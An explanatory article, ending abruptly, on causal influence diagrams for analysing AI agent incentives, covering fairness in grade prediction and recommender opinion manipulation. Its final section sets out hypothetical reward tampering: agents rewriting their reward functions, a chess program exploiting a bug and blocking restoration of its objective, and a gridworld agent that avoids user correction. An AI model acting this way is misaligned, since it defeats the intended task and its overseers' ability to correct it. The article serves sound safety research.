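# Redirectability, reward tampering, ambition and other agent incentives defined with causal influence diagrams

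## Causal influence diagrams and the questions they answer

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem that shows what a decision-maker can observe, what it can affect and which outcomes count as success. Decision analysts have drawn similar graphs since the 1970s to help people choose well. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and several universities have used CIDs to predict how machines will behave. They ask whether one can tell what a system will have reason to do from how it is set up, before anyone builds it.

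*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of why a designer would care about a system's incentives. A firm may want a classifier of job applicants that makes no use of ethnicity, and someone who trains a system on rewards would not want it to take control of the mechanism that issues them. Nobody programs in such behaviour. If it appears, it does so because it helps the system achieve its goal in its environment. The paper calls these secondary objectives incentives, and aims to let designers find them by looking at a graph of the set-up.

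### Rewards, policies and time steps

Many of these systems are reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that choose actions to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that some scoring process computes. The standard mathematical model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$, and the next state follows with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$. Each state yields a reward $R_t$. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action from what it observes, and the agent's aim is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

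Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid as their running example. The agent walks about the grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. One region is the goal area, and the reward at each step is

$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

The state here is the position of everything on the grid, and a good policy pushes diamonds into the goal area and keeps rocks out.

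"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same over time and that the agent can freely choose its actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues regard these assumptions as fairly harmless, because the "state" can include as much as the modeller likes, up to the whole universe. They do question the assumption that a designer can attach a reward to each state so that collecting reward amounts to doing the task.

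### How to read a diagram

A CID has three types of node. Squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities (numbers that the agent is trying to make large), and circles are chance nodes, which represent everything else. Solid arrows into chance nodes or utilities represent causal influence, while dotted arrows into decisions, called information links, show what information the agent has when it chooses. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point.

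*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, includes about the smallest useful diagram, an MDP with a single step. Its four nodes are the first state $S_1$, the action $A_1$, the second state $S_2$ and the reward $R_2$. Solid arrows run from $S_1$ and $A_1$ to $S_2$, because the first state and the action together determine the second state. Another solid arrow runs from $S_2$ to $R_2$. A dotted arrow runs from $S_1$ to $A_1$, because the agent observes $S_1$ before choosing $A_1$.

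A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow that is present. No arrow goes from $A_1$ directly to $R_2$, so in this model the agent can raise its reward only by changing the state. An arrow that is present only allows one variable to affect another, and in a particular case the effect may be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore stress in their reward tampering paper that a diagram can rule out a reason for doing something but never prove that the reason exists.

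Longer processes repeat the pattern, with $S_2$ and a new action $A_2$ leading into $S_3$, and so on. (Textbooks often draw an MDP with one node for each possible state and an arrow for each possible move. A CID is a different picture: it has one node per quantity per time step.)

If the agent does not know in advance how the grid will respond to its pushes, the modeller adds a node $\Theta^T$ for the unknown transition rule. This node has solid arrows into the later states and no information link to any decision. Past states and actions are evidence about $\Theta^T$, so the modeller also adds dotted arrows from them to the later decisions. These extra links are unnecessary when the rule is known, because an optimal policy then needs only the current state.

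Adding one arrow to a causal influence diagram can change what a system has reason to do. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents diagrams for about a dozen proposed ways of building advanced AI, including a question-answering system that earns reward when its answers turn out to be correct. Suppose the system is asked to predict a stock's price in a week. If nobody trades on the answer, no arrow connects the answer to the later price, and the system can earn reward only by forecasting well. If traders act on the answer, the diagram includes that arrow, which creates a path from the system's decision through the market to its reward. A trusted forecast of bankruptcy may then cause the bankruptcy, earning the system full reward for a correct answer.

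In 2017 the researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, and the first paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues shows how it works on the graph. After submitting the question, the users flip a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and set the reward to zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and at the end of the week a machine compares it with the true price and sets the reward to 1 or −1. The path is broken in both cases, because heads removes the arrows into the reward and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the market. One can see this without knowing which learning algorithm the system uses.

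### Interventions and the online lecture

Structural causal models give a precise meaning to the claim that an effect runs "through the market". In such a model, every variable in the graph is a deterministic function of its parents and its own background variable. The background variables are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness, so fixing their values $\varepsilon$ determines every other variable.

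Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the formalism using the example of a lecture. Let $L$ be whether the lecture is online, $A$ the attendance and $T$ the students' test performance. Putting the lecture online changes attendance, which changes test performance. It can also affect test performance directly.

An intervention, written $do(L = l)$, sets $L$ to the value $l$ and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. This differs from learning the value of $L$. If lecturers tended to go online during flu outbreaks, learning that a lecture was online would be evidence of flu, but ordering it to be held online would not. $A_l$ and $T_l$ are the attendance and test performance that would result from the intervention.

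The nested counterfactual $T_{A_l}$ is the test performance that would result if the lecture stayed in the lecture hall but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. To use invented numbers, suppose 80 students attend in person and only 50 would attend if the lecture were online. The average test score is 40, plus half a point per student attending, plus 10 if the lecture is online, because students can watch it twice.

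| Situation | Lecture online? | Attendance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are, $T$ | no | 80 | 80 |
| Intervention, $T_l$ | yes | 50 | 75 |
| Nested counterfactual, $T_{A_l}$ | no | 50 | 65 |

Going online lowers scores by 5 points overall. The nested counterfactual isolates the effect through attendance, which is a loss of 15 points. The direct benefit of the recording offsets 10 of those points. Formally, one first computes $a = A_l(\varepsilon)$ and then $T_a(\varepsilon)$, using the same $\varepsilon$ both times so that the students, illnesses and exam stay the same.

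Modellers use deterministic functions because $\varepsilon$ must stay the same. A table of probabilities for $T$ given $A$ and $L$ does not determine what this particular class would have scored under other conditions. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that the functions force modellers to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that this arbitrary choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants exact numbers from such a model. It matters much less for conclusions that rest on the absence of a path, since those hold for every choice of functions that fits the graph.

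### Adding a decision-maker

So far nobody in the lecture example is choosing anything. Carey and colleagues replace $L$ with a decision $D$ by the lecturer and make test performance the utility $U$. The result is a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which consists of

- a CID,
- a background variable for each node,
- a function for every node except the decision, giving its value from its parents and its background variable,
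- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The decision $D$ has no function until the agent chooses one, called the policy $\pi$. The policy may depend only on the nodes with information links into $D$ and a private source of randomness. Once the policy is filled in, the SCIM is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested counterfactuals apply as before. A policy is optimal if it maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected total of the utility nodes. With the invented numbers above, the optimal policy is to stay in the lecture hall.

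Carey and colleagues then extend the example. The lecturer now knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, and has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, which affect nothing relevant. Some students may fall ill, but the lecturer cannot know that in advance. Intuitively, the number of graduate students should influence the decision and the reviews should not. The lecturer might also use the decision to control attendance, but cannot use it to control illness. The formal definitions of incentives express these intuitions as statements about all optimal policies.

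Allowing only a single decision is a less severe restriction than it may seem for agents that act over thousands of steps, because one can treat the choice of an entire policy for an MDP as that decision.

Assuming optimal policies is the more serious idealisation. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. Another problem is that many systems receive no reward once they are in use, because their training is over and their policy is frozen. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues accept that the utility is then "a kind of fiction". They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it is enough that treating the system as a maximiser of its training reward predicts its behaviour well. Whether it does is an empirical question that cannot be settled with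 a diagram.

### From advising people to predicting machines

The CID descends from the influence diagram, which came out of decision analysis. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) traces the diagram's first use to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The region had too many possible scenarios for the usual tool, a decision tree, which branches at every event and every choice. At first, the diagrams were just a way to arrive at smaller trees with fewer probabilities to assess. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), which first appeared in a 1984 collection, presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and that people without technical training can easily understand. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) calls the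 diagram ubiquitous.

Influence diagrams caught on less among researchers in automated reasoning. In *Influence Diagrams – Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Judea Pearl says this was because they lacked formal foundations, such as an explicit account of which variables are independent of each other and efficient procedures for inference. Bayesian networks, graphs in which each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, were built around those features and replaced influence diagrams in that field.

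Pearl's other contribution, the theory of interventions, matters more here. Arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal. In 1995, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, who wanted to base causality on decision theory rather than interventions, required only that anything a decision affects be downstream of it. They doubted that it always makes sense to talk about intervening on a variable, such as a person's sex. A CID follows Pearl in requiring every arrow except the information links to be causal. This lets us ask about control over any node without first adding an explicit decision to control it.

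Before 2019, researchers analysed such graphs mostly to save computation. If a graph showed that an observation could never improve a decision, they could delete its information link and find the best policy faster. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, which it describes with the words "we invert the perspective". Designers can use the same deletion to identify information that an optimal system has no use for. As the paper acknowledges, causal arrows in influence diagrams were not new. Jern and Kemp (2011) and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) had used them to model how people decide. The new element was applying the analysis to machine learning systems, whose objectives designers know because they chose them.

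### Where the names of the properties come from

*Agent Incentives* is also the source of three terms that recur in this field. Near the beginning, it says that CIDs had already helped people understand "an agent's redirectability, ambition, tendency to tamper with reward", along with other properties, and cites six papers in a single bracket. It does not define redirectability or ambition, or say which paper covers which property.

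Reward tampering has a paper with that title. Ambition must refer to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, although the closing discussion of *Agent Incentives* lists it under "conservatism". Redirectability is harder to place. The most likely candidates are Koen Holtman's 2020 work on agents whose goals people can keep revising, and a 2021 paper by Langlois and Everitt on how agents respond when users interrupt or override them. The progress report by Everitt, Carey and colleagues gives some support for Holtman's work, because it mentions an outside use of CIDs in a framework for making agents indifferent to human interventions, and indifference is Holtman's method.

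The claim that the diagrams "aided" understanding is also stronger for some of these papers than for others. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) includes a CID of an agent with a special safety layer, but notes that the same diagram fits the baseline agent, which lacks the layer, equally well. Because the two agents share a diagram but differ in whether they accept new goals, the diagram cannot define redirectability, and the definition has to come from the equations. His later *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that drawing indifference methods as CIDs was much harder than expected.

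## Four general incentives and how to read them from a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable can have in a decision problem, and give a test for each that needs only the graph. Two concern information. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by knowing it before deciding. The agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on that variable. The other two concern control. A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision affects utility through that variable.

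For the lecturer deciding whether to teach online, student illness has value of information and value of control, because the lecturer would do better by foreseeing or preventing it. But the lecturer can do neither, so there is no response incentive or instrumental control incentive on illness. These two incentives depend on what the agent can already do, while value of information and value of control describe what would help it if it could do more.

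### Which observations an agent can ignore

Three of the four graphical tests depend on finding observations that an optimal agent can ignore. The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions, but does not want to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The predictor observes the applicant's high school and gender, and its decision is the predicted grade. The utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. In this hypothetical cohort, gender has no effect on education or grades.

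Whether an observation is useful depends on what else the agent knows. The graph shows this through a property called d-separation, which Verma and Pearl defined in 1988. Take any path between two variables, following arrows in either direction, and suppose we already know the values of some set of variables $Z$. Then

- a chain $X \to W \to Y$ or a fork $X \leftarrow W \to Y$ carries information between $X$ and $Y$ unless $W$ is in $Z$,
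- a collider $X \to W \leftarrow Y$ carries no information unless $W$, or something downstream of $W$, is in $Z$.

One blocked link blocks the whole path. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, it d-separates them, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, and the two are then independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph. (A path also counts as blocked if one of its endpoints is in $Z$.)

Colliders work the other way round. Unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. In the lecture example, illness and the number of graduate students are independent. But if we learn that attendance was low, ruling out illness makes an unusual number of graduate students a more likely explanation.

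An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from the utility nodes downstream of the decision:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utilities that the decision can affect. The conditioning set includes $D$ because the agent is comparing decisions. The criterion tests whether $X$ would still provide information about utility, given any decision and the other observations.

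Gender fails this test, so it is nonrequisite. Its only arrow goes into the predicted grade, and two paths lead from there to accuracy. The first continues straight to accuracy, and knowing the prediction blocks it. The second goes back to high school, then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this second path, so knowing it doesn't block the path, but knowing the high school does. High school is requisite because neither gender nor the prediction blocks its path through education and grade to accuracy.

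Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram, $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$. There is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links. To construct one, Everitt and colleagues start from any optimal policy and pick one possible combination of values for the nonrequisite observations. Under the new policy, the agent always acts as if it had observed those values. This loses no expected utility, because the nonrequisite observations carry no information about utility once the agent knows the remaining observations.

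### Value of information

Let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model $\mathcal{M}$. A variable $X$ has value of information if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}),$$

where the first model includes an information link from $X$ to the decision and the second lacks it. The definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, since the extra link would otherwise create a cycle. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a fair coin. A player who earns 1 for guessing how it landed can expect 0.5 without seeing it and 1 after seeing it, so the value of information is 0.5.

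To test whether a graph admits value of information for $X$, we add the link $X \to D$ and check whether $X$ is then requisite. A graph *admits* value of information for $X$ if at least one model with that graph has it, and a model *has* it if the inequality holds with that model's functions and probabilities. The same distinction between having and admitting applies to the other three properties.

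A graphical test is sound if whatever it rules out is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Researchers have known since the 1990s that the test for value of information is sound, and *Agent Incentives* tentatively claims the first correct proof that it is also complete. Completeness is harder to prove because an open path from $X$ to utility only means that utility may depend on $X$. $X$ might make utility more erratic without changing which decision is best, and then observing it would be worth nothing. The proof therefore has to construct, for every graph with an open path, a model in which the agent does worse without the observation. Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt skipped this step. Their test, read literally, would also wrongly classify high school as useless to the grade predictor.

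### Response incentives and unfair predictions

A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision, that is, if $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables. There is a response incentive on $X$ if all optimal policies respond to $X$. A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

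Some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If no path leads from $X$ to any of those observations, setting $X$ to a new value cannot change what this policy decides. The incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to $X$, so the absence of a path is enough to rule it out.

In the grade example, the minimal reduction keeps the path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. It drops the link from gender, so there is no response incentive on gender. An optimal predictor could still treat men and women differently, for example by giving men one of two equally accurate predictions and women the other, but the task gives it no incentive to do so.

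This matters for fairness because of a standard called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy meets it with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and every pair of values $a, a'$ of the attribute. In words, take an applicant with a particular record and race, and ask what the prediction would have been if their race had been different, along with everything that race affects. If the answer can differ from the actual prediction, the policy is counterfactually unfair. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it.

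Their remedy is to stop showing the predictor the applicant's high school. This removes the path from race to the prediction, and so removes the response incentive. But in this diagram it leaves the predictor with only gender, so the predictor can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

Hiding the high school from the predictor also changes the value of information. While the predictor sees the high school, race has a response incentive, but it has no value of information because it would add nothing to the predictor's existing inputs. Once the high school is hidden, race has no response incentive, but the diagram admits value of information for it because race is evidence about the high school. This matters to designers because any new input that correlates with race would bring the unfairness back.

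Papers differ on which of the two properties indicates unfairness. In their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues suggested requiring both. In their example, a system estimates accident risk from an applicant's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded. There can be a response incentive on race, but once the system has the address, race itself adds nothing to the estimate, so a test that requires both properties finds no incentive for unfairness. The grade predictor would pass this test for the same reason. *Agent Incentives* treats a response incentive alone as enough to indicate unfairness.

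Some researchers think counterfactual fairness is too blunt a standard. Carey recounts Silvia Chiappa's discussion of admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates. This effect of gender counts as counterfactually unfair, but Chiappa argues that the college was not being unfair. Accommodating her view requires specifying which causal paths are objectionable, and a response incentive does not distinguish between paths.

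In safety problems, the designer may want a response incentive. For example, a system that should shut down when someone presses a button needs an incentive to respond to the button.

### Value of control, and why a chess program would "want" a resignation

A variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing how $X$ behaves as well as choosing its policy:

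$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

Here $g^X$ is a new function for $X$ that may use only $X$'s parents and background variable, and $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the model with $g^X$ in place of the usual function. In the coin game, a player who can set the coin to heads wins every time without looking, so the value of control is also 0.5.

A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. The reduction is needed because some paths to utility pass through the decision using information the agent can ignore. For example, gender affects accuracy through the predicted grade, but an optimal predictor can ignore gender and so would gain nothing by setting it.

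High school, however, passes the test for value of control. If the predictor could send every applicant to the same kind of school, their grades might be easier to predict. But it can't, which is the problem with using value of control to forecast behaviour. The first paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, from 2019, used it that way and called it an "intervention incentive". The paper called value of information an "observation incentive".

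Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that these definitions include things the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of causing it. A pilot would have an observation incentive on the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. They introduced response incentives and control incentives to describe what shapes an agent's decisions. *Agent Incentives* kept both, lengthened the second name to "instrumental control incentive", and restored the decision analysts' names for the older concepts.

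### Instrumental control incentives

The new definition uses the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. This is the utility that would result if the agent's actual decision stood but $X$ took the value it would have had under a different decision $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that can occur and some alternative decision $d$ give

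$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0.$$

Statisticians call this expected difference a natural indirect effect of the decision through $X$.

In the lecture example, staying in the hall is optimal and scores 80. It would score 65 if attendance were at its online level, so there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

The inequality has no direction, and this can mislead. Suppose the online recording adds 20 points instead of 10. Going online now gives $40 + 25 + 20 = 85$ and becomes the best choice, although it still reduces attendance from 80 to 50. With the lecture online and attendance at its old level, the score would be 100. Since 100 differs from 85, there is still an instrumental control incentive on attendance, but the lecturer is putting up with the empty seats rather than aiming for them. (Definitions of intention try to capture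 that difference.)

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Proving that the incentive is impossible without such a path takes only two cases:

- If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then changing the decision does not change $X$. So $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$, and setting $X$ to the value it already has leaves utility as it was.
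- If no path leads from $X$ to any utility node, then setting $X$ to any value at all leaves utility as it was.

Either way $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$, so the expected difference is zero. This argument does not depend on the policy being optimal, so it also applies to a badly trained agent. If there is no path, the agent's decision does not affect its utility through $X$, whatever its policy.

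To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a model for any graph with such a path. Every variable can be 0 or 1. Each node on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is $D = 1$, with utility 1. Giving $X$ the value it would have had under $D = 0$ sends a 0 down the rest of the path, and utility falls to 0. So no test that uses only the graph can correctly rule out the incentive for more variables. Showing that an incentive is absent despite a path requires knowing something about the functions.

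### A recommender worked through with numbers

The second example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. The user's original opinion is upstream of everything else in the diagram, and the system cannot change it, so it admits value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The user's influenced opinion lies on a path from the posts to the clicks, so it admits both value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

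For an invented numerical version, let $D$ be the kind of post the system keeps showing, with 0 for neutral and 1 for provocative. The user's opinion starts at 0 and afterwards equals $D$, so $O = D$. The expected click rate is

$$U = 0.3 + 0.1D + 0.4DO.$$

| Situation | Post $D$ | Opinion $O$ | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
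| Provocative post | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Provocative post, opinion as the neutral post would leave it | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the system earns reward for actual clicks, the provocative post is optimal, with a click rate of 0.8. If the system showed this post but the user's opinion $O$ were what the neutral post would have produced, the click rate would fall to 0.4. Half of the clicks therefore come from changing the user's opinion, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on $O$.

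The value of control for $O$ is nonetheless zero. The formula cannot exceed 0.8, and the system already gets 0.8 by choosing the right post, so setting the opinion directly would add nothing. *Agent Incentives* calls the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This holds at the level of graphs, because any path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node contains a path from $X$ to that node, so a graph that admits the incentive also admits value of control. In a particular model, however, an agent can have the incentive even though value of control is zero, because it already exercises all the control it could use.

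Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. In the example, this model uses the original opinion $O = 0$ and predicts $0.3 + 0.1D$. The provocative post is still optimal, now with reward 0.4. Resetting the opinion to 0 leaves that reward unchanged, so the system no longer has an instrumental control incentive on $O$. But it still shows the same post, and the user's opinion moves just as far. An instrumental control incentive covers only effects that contribute to the agent's utility. *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces.

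The redesign does change behaviour when provocative posts raise clicks only by changing users' opinions. Suppose the true click rate were $0.3 - 0.1D + 0.6DO$, so that users dislike provocative posts until the posts have changed their opinions. A system rewarded for actual clicks would still choose the provocative post, because its click rate is 0.8 and the neutral post's is 0.3. With the redesign, the system is rewarded for clicks predicted from the original opinion. It switches to neutral posts, because the predicted rate is 0.2 for the provocative post and 0.3 for the neutral one.

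The result then depends on how the designers train the predictor. If they use records of users who have been reading one kind of post for months, those records show a rate of 0.3 for neutral posts and 0.8 for provocative ones. A predictor trained on them gives provocative posts full credit for the opinions they create, and the system goes back to showing provocative posts. The diagram still has no arrow from the opinion to the reward, so there is still no formal incentive on $O$. Everitt and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest training the predictor on posts offered individually. Carey and colleagues make the more general point that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable serves as a proxy for it. I give this caveat more weight than either paper does, because the records a company already has are usually contaminated in this way.

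### What the arrows cannot settle

The path from posts through opinion to clicks shows only that an instrumental control incentive is possible. Suppose the opinion shift adds 0.4 to the click rate of half the users and subtracts 0.4 from that of the other half, and the system cannot tell the two groups apart. The shift does not change the average click rate, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the opinion, even though every user's clicks depend on it. If the system can observe which group a user belongs to, it will show provocative posts to the first group and gain 0.4 from each changed opinion. There is then an instrumental control incentive, although the path from decision to utility is the same in both cases.

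For the same reason, the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A recommender that gets one click in a million by shifting opinions has the same diagram as one that gets most of its clicks that way. Everitt and colleagues add that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

Every test except the one for value of information also depends on the arrows being causal, and data alone may not determine which arrows are right. In the first recommender, $O$ always equals $D$, so one can rewrite the click rate as $0.3 + 0.5D$ and drop the arrow from opinion to clicks. Both diagrams predict the same clicks for every policy, but only the one with the arrow admits an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. Response incentives have the same problem. Reversing the arrow from race to high school would fit the same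 statistics but leave no path from race to the prediction. Everitt, Fox and colleagues also stress in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

Experiments only partly help with this. The nested counterfactual combines one decision with the consequences of another, and nobody can observe both for the same user at the same moment. Carey notes that estimating such quantities requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Ruling out an incentive because a path is missing avoids this estimation, provided that the path really is missing.

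### Side effects and the revised paper

Carey, Langlois and colleagues later extended *Agent Incentives* in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a chapter of Carey's thesis. Its main addition is the impact incentive, which covers the variables that an agent will affect when it behaves optimally, whether or not the effect helps it gain utility. The user's opinion is such a variable in the redesigned recommender, because the post that yields the most reward changes that opinion even though the system gains nothing from the change.

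Impact incentives have their own sound and complete graphical test, which flags every variable flagged by the test for instrumental control incentives, and some others. The paper uses the concept to explain the purpose of impact measures, which penalize an agent for disturbing its surroundings. Removing an instrumental control incentive stops the agent from benefiting from a change but doesn't prevent the change, so a designer who wants to prevent it needs another safeguard.

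The revised paper also extends the earlier definitions from single variables to sets of variables, which matters when information is redundant. Suppose an agent sees two thermometers that always agree. Some optimal policy ignores the first and some optimal policy ignores the second, so neither has a response incentive by itself. But every optimal policy responds to the pair. A designer who checked the thermometers one at a time would wrongly conclude that temperature readings do not influence the agent. The paper also adds material on intention, objectives that count only some causal paths, and diagrams with several decisions.

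A smaller change in the revised paper clarifies some of the vocabulary by giving redirectability, ambition and reward tampering separate citations. For ambition, it cites Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter. For redirectability, it cites *Pitfalls in Learning a Reward Function Online*, a 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, and a 2023 paper on human control by Carey and Everitt. The new list does not include Holtman's work, which looked like a natural candidate. *Agent Incentives* came out before the 2023 paper, so its original remark about redirectability most likely referred to Armstrong's work on agents that learn their reward function while acting on it.

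## Tampering with the reward function

Reward tampering has a clearer meaning than redirectability, because one paper defines it and analyses it in detail. In that paper, Everitt and colleagues use the term for behaviour that changes the objective to fit the world, whereas an agent normally earns reward by changing the world to fit the objective. An agent can tamper by altering the function that computes its reward, or by giving that function false information, for example by gluing a picture in front of a camera. The function is easier to analyse than the information it receives, because it is usually a program on a nearby computer that designers can read and run at any time.

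*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update and replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the program's utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. After issuing that command, the program gains nothing from good moves and only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. Both cases are hypothetical, but they require only that the agent's actions can change its reward function.

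### A model in which the reward function can change

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function that stays the same throughout. To represent tampering, Everitt and colleagues split it into a fixed formula $R$ and a parameter $\Theta_t$, which fills in the details at time $t$, such as how many points a diamond earns. Together these make up the implemented reward function. Another parameter, $\Theta_*$, fills in the details as the designers intended. The agent receives the observed reward $R_t$, while the designers care about the intended reward $R^*_t$:

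$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

The implemented parameter changes from step to step according to the distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$. This distribution depends on $\Theta_*$ because the user, who knows the intended task, sometimes corrects the reward function. It depends on $S_t$ and $A_t$ because the agent may change the reward function or affect whether the user gets a chance to correct it.

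Legitimate corrections and tampering both change $\Theta_t$, so these probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues therefore also specify a set of permitted combinations of state and action, which represents the conditions under which the designers meant the reward function to work. An agent tampers when it breaks these conditions to influence the function.

In a diagram with three time steps, the designers want the agent's first action to earn reward through its effect on the world. The shortest such path is $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, and another continues from $S_2$ to the next state and its reward. But the diagram also contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, and a longer one that continues through $\Theta_3$ to $R_3$. The agent can use these paths to raise its reward without improving the state. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive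 on $\Theta_2$. The agent has no such incentive if, for example, the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

### Rocks and diamonds with a user

Everitt and colleagues turn this model into a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward is now

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

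Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent steps on that tile, the parameter's sign flips. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1, which is the intended reward function.

The agent starts with the wrong function, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user's tile is next to the agent's starting position and a wall blocks the direct way to the goal area, so avoiding the user takes a detour. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

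An optimal standard agent breaks these conditions. It sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, which all fit in the goal area. The agent then receives 3 points per step, while the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$.

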